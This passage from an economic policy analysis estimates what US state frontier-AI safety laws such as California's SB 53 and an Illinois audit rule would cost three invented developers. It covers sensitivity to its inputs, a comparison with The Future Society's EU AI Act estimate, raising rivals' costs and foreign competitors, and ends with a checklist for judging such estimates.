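Arguments about baselines are mostly about the leading companies, because the choice of baseline matters most for them. The Leader's cost is almost 15 times higher if the analyst ignores what it already does. The Entrant does little now, so its highest figure is less than 1.4 times its lowest.

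### The inputs that move the answer

The Laggard is the most useful company for testing the inputs because it could plausibly be doing much more or much less than outsiders think. Its total for both laws under current practice is $12.5 million. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Low setting | Total | High setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases that need tests and a report | 3 a year | $10.3m | 12 a year | $29.6m |
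| In-house testing already done | All of it | $5.7m | None of it | $19.3m |
| What the framework promises | Only what the company does now | $2.7m | As in the estimate | $12.5m |
| Computing for tests, per model | $0.5m | $11.5m | $5m | $20.5m |
| Staff pay | 50% lower | $8.5m | 50% higher | $16.4m |
| Weight security already in place | All of it | $10.5m | Half of it | $15.5m |
| Audit fee, with staff time to match | $219,000 | $11.9m | $1m | $13.5m |
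| Hours per internal-risk summary | 80 | $12.5m | 250 | $12.7m |

Paperwork has little effect on the total. Tripling the hours for the quarterly summaries adds $0.2 million, although business groups singled those summaries out as an unnecessary burden in the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. The audit fee is the most uncertain price in the estimate, but varying it changes the total by less than $2 million.

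The number of releases matters most, and the company partly controls it, because its framework has to say which updates count as substantial modifications. The company fully controls the third input, what its framework promises. If the Laggard's framework promised only what the company already does, most of the cost would disappear, but the law would also change almost nothing. The second input, how much the company already does, can't be determined from published documents. The Laggard's total would be $2.7 million if it had been doing all the testing and security work without disclosing it, and $27.4 million if it had been doing nothing.

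Delay could cost more than all of these. Suppose the Laggard takes in $4 billion a year, or $77 million a week, and each of its four releases a year slips by a week. If 1% of a week's revenue depended on the new model, the delays would cost $3.1 million a year. If 5% did, they would cost $15.4 million, more than the rest of the estimate. Some of that revenue would arrive a week late instead of being lost, so even the 1% figure may be too high.

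### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society published its figures in December 2023, as the final negotiations on the EU AI Act approached. It estimated that the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models, Article 28b, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in each model. It called this "negligible" and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed The Future Society among the supporters of SB 1047.

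The range mostly reflects the size of the model rather than uncertainty. The lower figure is for a model trained with 10^26 operations and the higher one for a model trained with 10^24.

| | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra in-house evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documents and quality system | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | about €0.8m | about €1.4m |
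| Investment in the model | €61m | €1,993m |
| Share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Compliance costs rise by less than a factor of two between the two columns, while the investment grows 33-fold. The outside evaluation costs more for the larger model partly because The Future Society expected 90% of such models to fail the first time and need a second evaluation. SB 53 has no pass mark, so the worked estimate leaves out repeat evaluations.

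The study used current practice as its baseline, so it counted only the costs it attributed to Article 28b. It described its five-person team as additional to the red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that "all of the companies affected" had already set up. That assumption was fair for OpenAI, but it would leave out most of the added cost for a company like the Entrant. The study also did not estimate the cost of protecting model weights, the second-largest item in the worked estimate.

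In the worked estimate, the added cost per model is about $0.5 million for the Leader, $3.1 million for the Laggard and $5 million for the Entrant. The Future Society's figure of about $1.5 million for a 10^26 model falls between the Leader's and the Laggard's. The two estimates agree fairly well, which is not surprising because several prices in one come from the other.

The percentages are much harder to compare because their denominators differ. The Future Society counted the full price of buying the chips and networking equipment because it considered capital to be what limits companies at the frontier. A developer that rents computing, or uses the same chips for several models, spends far less on each model. SB 1047 measured a model's cost by the market price of rented computing and set its threshold at $100 million. The same $1.5 million is 1.5% of $100 million, about 20 times the published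 share.

Budgets have also grown a great deal. In December 2023 The Future Society knew of only two private models above 10^25 operations and none above 10^26, so the top row of its table was hypothetical. Today every developer that the American state laws cover has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26. The Future Society's estimate of GPT-4's cost used OpenAI's 2022 accounts, which showed just over $400 million spent on computing and data and $89 million on staff. The invented Entrant, the smallest of the three companies here, spends more than that.

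Applying the study's method to a model trained with 10^27 operations gives a compliance cost of about €1.7 million on an investment of nearly €20 billion, or 0.008%. Newer chips do the same computation for less money, which lowers the investment, so the true share would be somewhat higher. The published 0.07% is therefore probably too high as a share of spending at the frontier, even if the study's costs in euros were too low. The Future Society called Article 28b an "upper bound" on the Act's requirements, but the final Code goes beyond it. The Code requires work that the study did not price, such as defending the weights against specified types of attacker and giving outsiders access after release.

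### Who pays

Laggards pay more than leaders because they have more left to do. Entrants also pay more relative to their spending because most of the work, such as a biological-weapons test, costs the same whatever the size of the company. If none of the three companies gets credit for existing practice, each faces the same $27.4 million bill, but that bill is 25 times as large a share of the Entrant's spending as of the Leader's.

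Financial auditing shows the same pattern. In 2006, Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported GAO figures showing that the smallest public companies paid their auditors a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. Congress later exempted many small companies from the most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules. The exemption saved them money but may have weakened their financial controls. In a sample of companies that had to correct their accounts in 2022 and 2023, GAO found that 73% of the exempt companies reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others.

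SB 53 protects small companies with a revenue threshold, but costs jump once a company crosses it. If a company like the Entrant increased its revenue by $10 million, from $495 million to $505 million, it would face nearly $20 million a year in new costs. The threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company is not protected. Latham & Watkins advises companies near the threshold to start building their compliance programmes well in advance. The Entrant could reduce its costs by writing a modest framework that promised only what it already does, in which case the two laws would cost it about $2.8 million a year, or 0.35% of its spending.

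Taxpayers pay as well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an estimate that the Office of Emergency Services might need "low millions of dollars annually" to receive and review reports. That could be more than the two laws add to the Leader's costs.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The Illinois audit and fee cost each of the three companies $1.26 million, which is 0.006% of the Leader's spending and 0.16% of the Entrant's.

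Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that rules about process favour established companies, which have hundreds of lawyers, over start-ups that may not have one. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many start-ups. Their main evidence is a study finding that, after Europe's privacy law, profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They add that compliance can divert a small company's engineers from everyday safety problems to unlikely catastrophes. The measures they criticise include the first version of New York's RAISE Act and a California bill on automated decisions, neither of which had SB 53's revenue threshold.

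Leading developers have helped shape these laws. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois amended its bill in response to concerns from Anthropic and others. The amendments covered auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of confidential information. Strict qualifications could raise fees by reducing the number of eligible auditors, and higher fees hurt small companies most. But a company also has an ordinary reason to want a competent auditor if that auditor will see its confidential information.

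The record on SB 53 does not fit the theory well. A developer that wanted to burden small rivals would have pushed for a low threshold, but Anthropic's letter to legislators praised the bill for exempting smaller companies. Three business associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the exemption, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model. Legislators kept the revenue threshold anyway.

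Supporters reply that the law creates a level playing field. In the worked estimate, without SB 53 the Leader spends $25.5 million a year on the listed work and the Laggard spends $14.9 million, so the Leader bears an extra $10.6 million for being careful. Under the act both spend $26.1 million. This change can fairly be described as raising a rival's costs or as ending the rival's free ride, and which description is better depends on whether the work protects the public. The $10.6 million is 0.05% of the Leader's total spending, which seems too little to explain why a leading company would lobby for a law. Reputation, influence over later rules and sincere belief in the policy are more likely motives.

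The argument about rivals' costs is most persuasive for mid-sized companies just over the threshold. The added cost is 2% or 3% of their spending, and they have to compete for two dozen specialists with companies that can pay more.

### Foreign developers

If American laws slow American companies but not Chinese ones, the cost matters for more than profits. On paper, SB 53 covers foreign companies too, because it defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, wherever that person is. The Illinois General Assembly's disclosure rule covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". By contrast, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal applied only to US persons, so it would have bound American developers but not their foreign competitors.

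In practice the reach is uneven. Alibaba's affiliates take in far more than $500 million a year, so it would be a large developer if it trained a big enough model. The three business associations cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of the smaller developers that the revenue test leaves out. Enforcement is harder against a foreign company that has no office in the United States and gives its model weights away, because the state has little to seize and nobody can stop Californians from downloading the files. States have more leverage over foreign companies that want American customers. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

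In the worst case for American companies, foreign rivals would pay nothing. If the Leader would have kept its current practices anyway, it would be at a disadvantage of $1.9 million a year and would lose no time, which could not plausibly affect who builds the best models. If it would otherwise have cut its testing in half, the disadvantage would be $11 million a year and, more importantly, perhaps a week per release.

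The competitiveness argument is stronger for the Laggard and the Entrant, which would have to add real work and delay while a foreign company of the same size might not. The law would also change these two companies' conduct the most, so exempting them to protect competitiveness would remove most of its effect on testing and security along with most of its cost. This reasoning does not apply in Europe, where the AI Act binds any provider that offers a large enough model and complying takes far more work.

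### Checking someone else's estimate

1. Find the baseline. If the estimate does not state what developers would do without the law, it is probably a gross cost.

2. See whether the benefits use the same baseline.

3. Check which text the analyst priced. The Future Society priced a 2023 draft article, and estimates of SB 53 from before September 2025 may include an audit that the final act lacks.

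4. Ask which company the figure describes. A figure for Anthropic says little about a company that has just crossed the threshold.

5. Separate the duties the law fixes from those the developer sets for itself. In the worked estimate the second group is 94% of the cost of SB 53.

6. Look at what the analyst divided by. The price of a data centre, the cost of one training run and a year's spending give very different percentages for the same bill.

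7. Look for missing items. Weight security, computing for tests, legal review and delay are the easiest to leave out. Remove anything that is not a developer's cost, such as the $2.5 million that California expected to spend planning a public computing cluster under the same act.

8. Check whether other laws already require the work, and whether the analyst has counted it twice or not at all.

9. Separate the first year from later ones. GAO found that audit fees jumped when a company first became subject to the rules and then generally levelled off.

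10. Change the largest inputs and see whether the conclusion survives. Be wary of a single figure with no range, above all for a company that publishes little.

11. Note who produced the figure and what they wanted. An estimate from an interested party can still be right, but its assumptions deserve a closer look wherever they all push the answer the same way.
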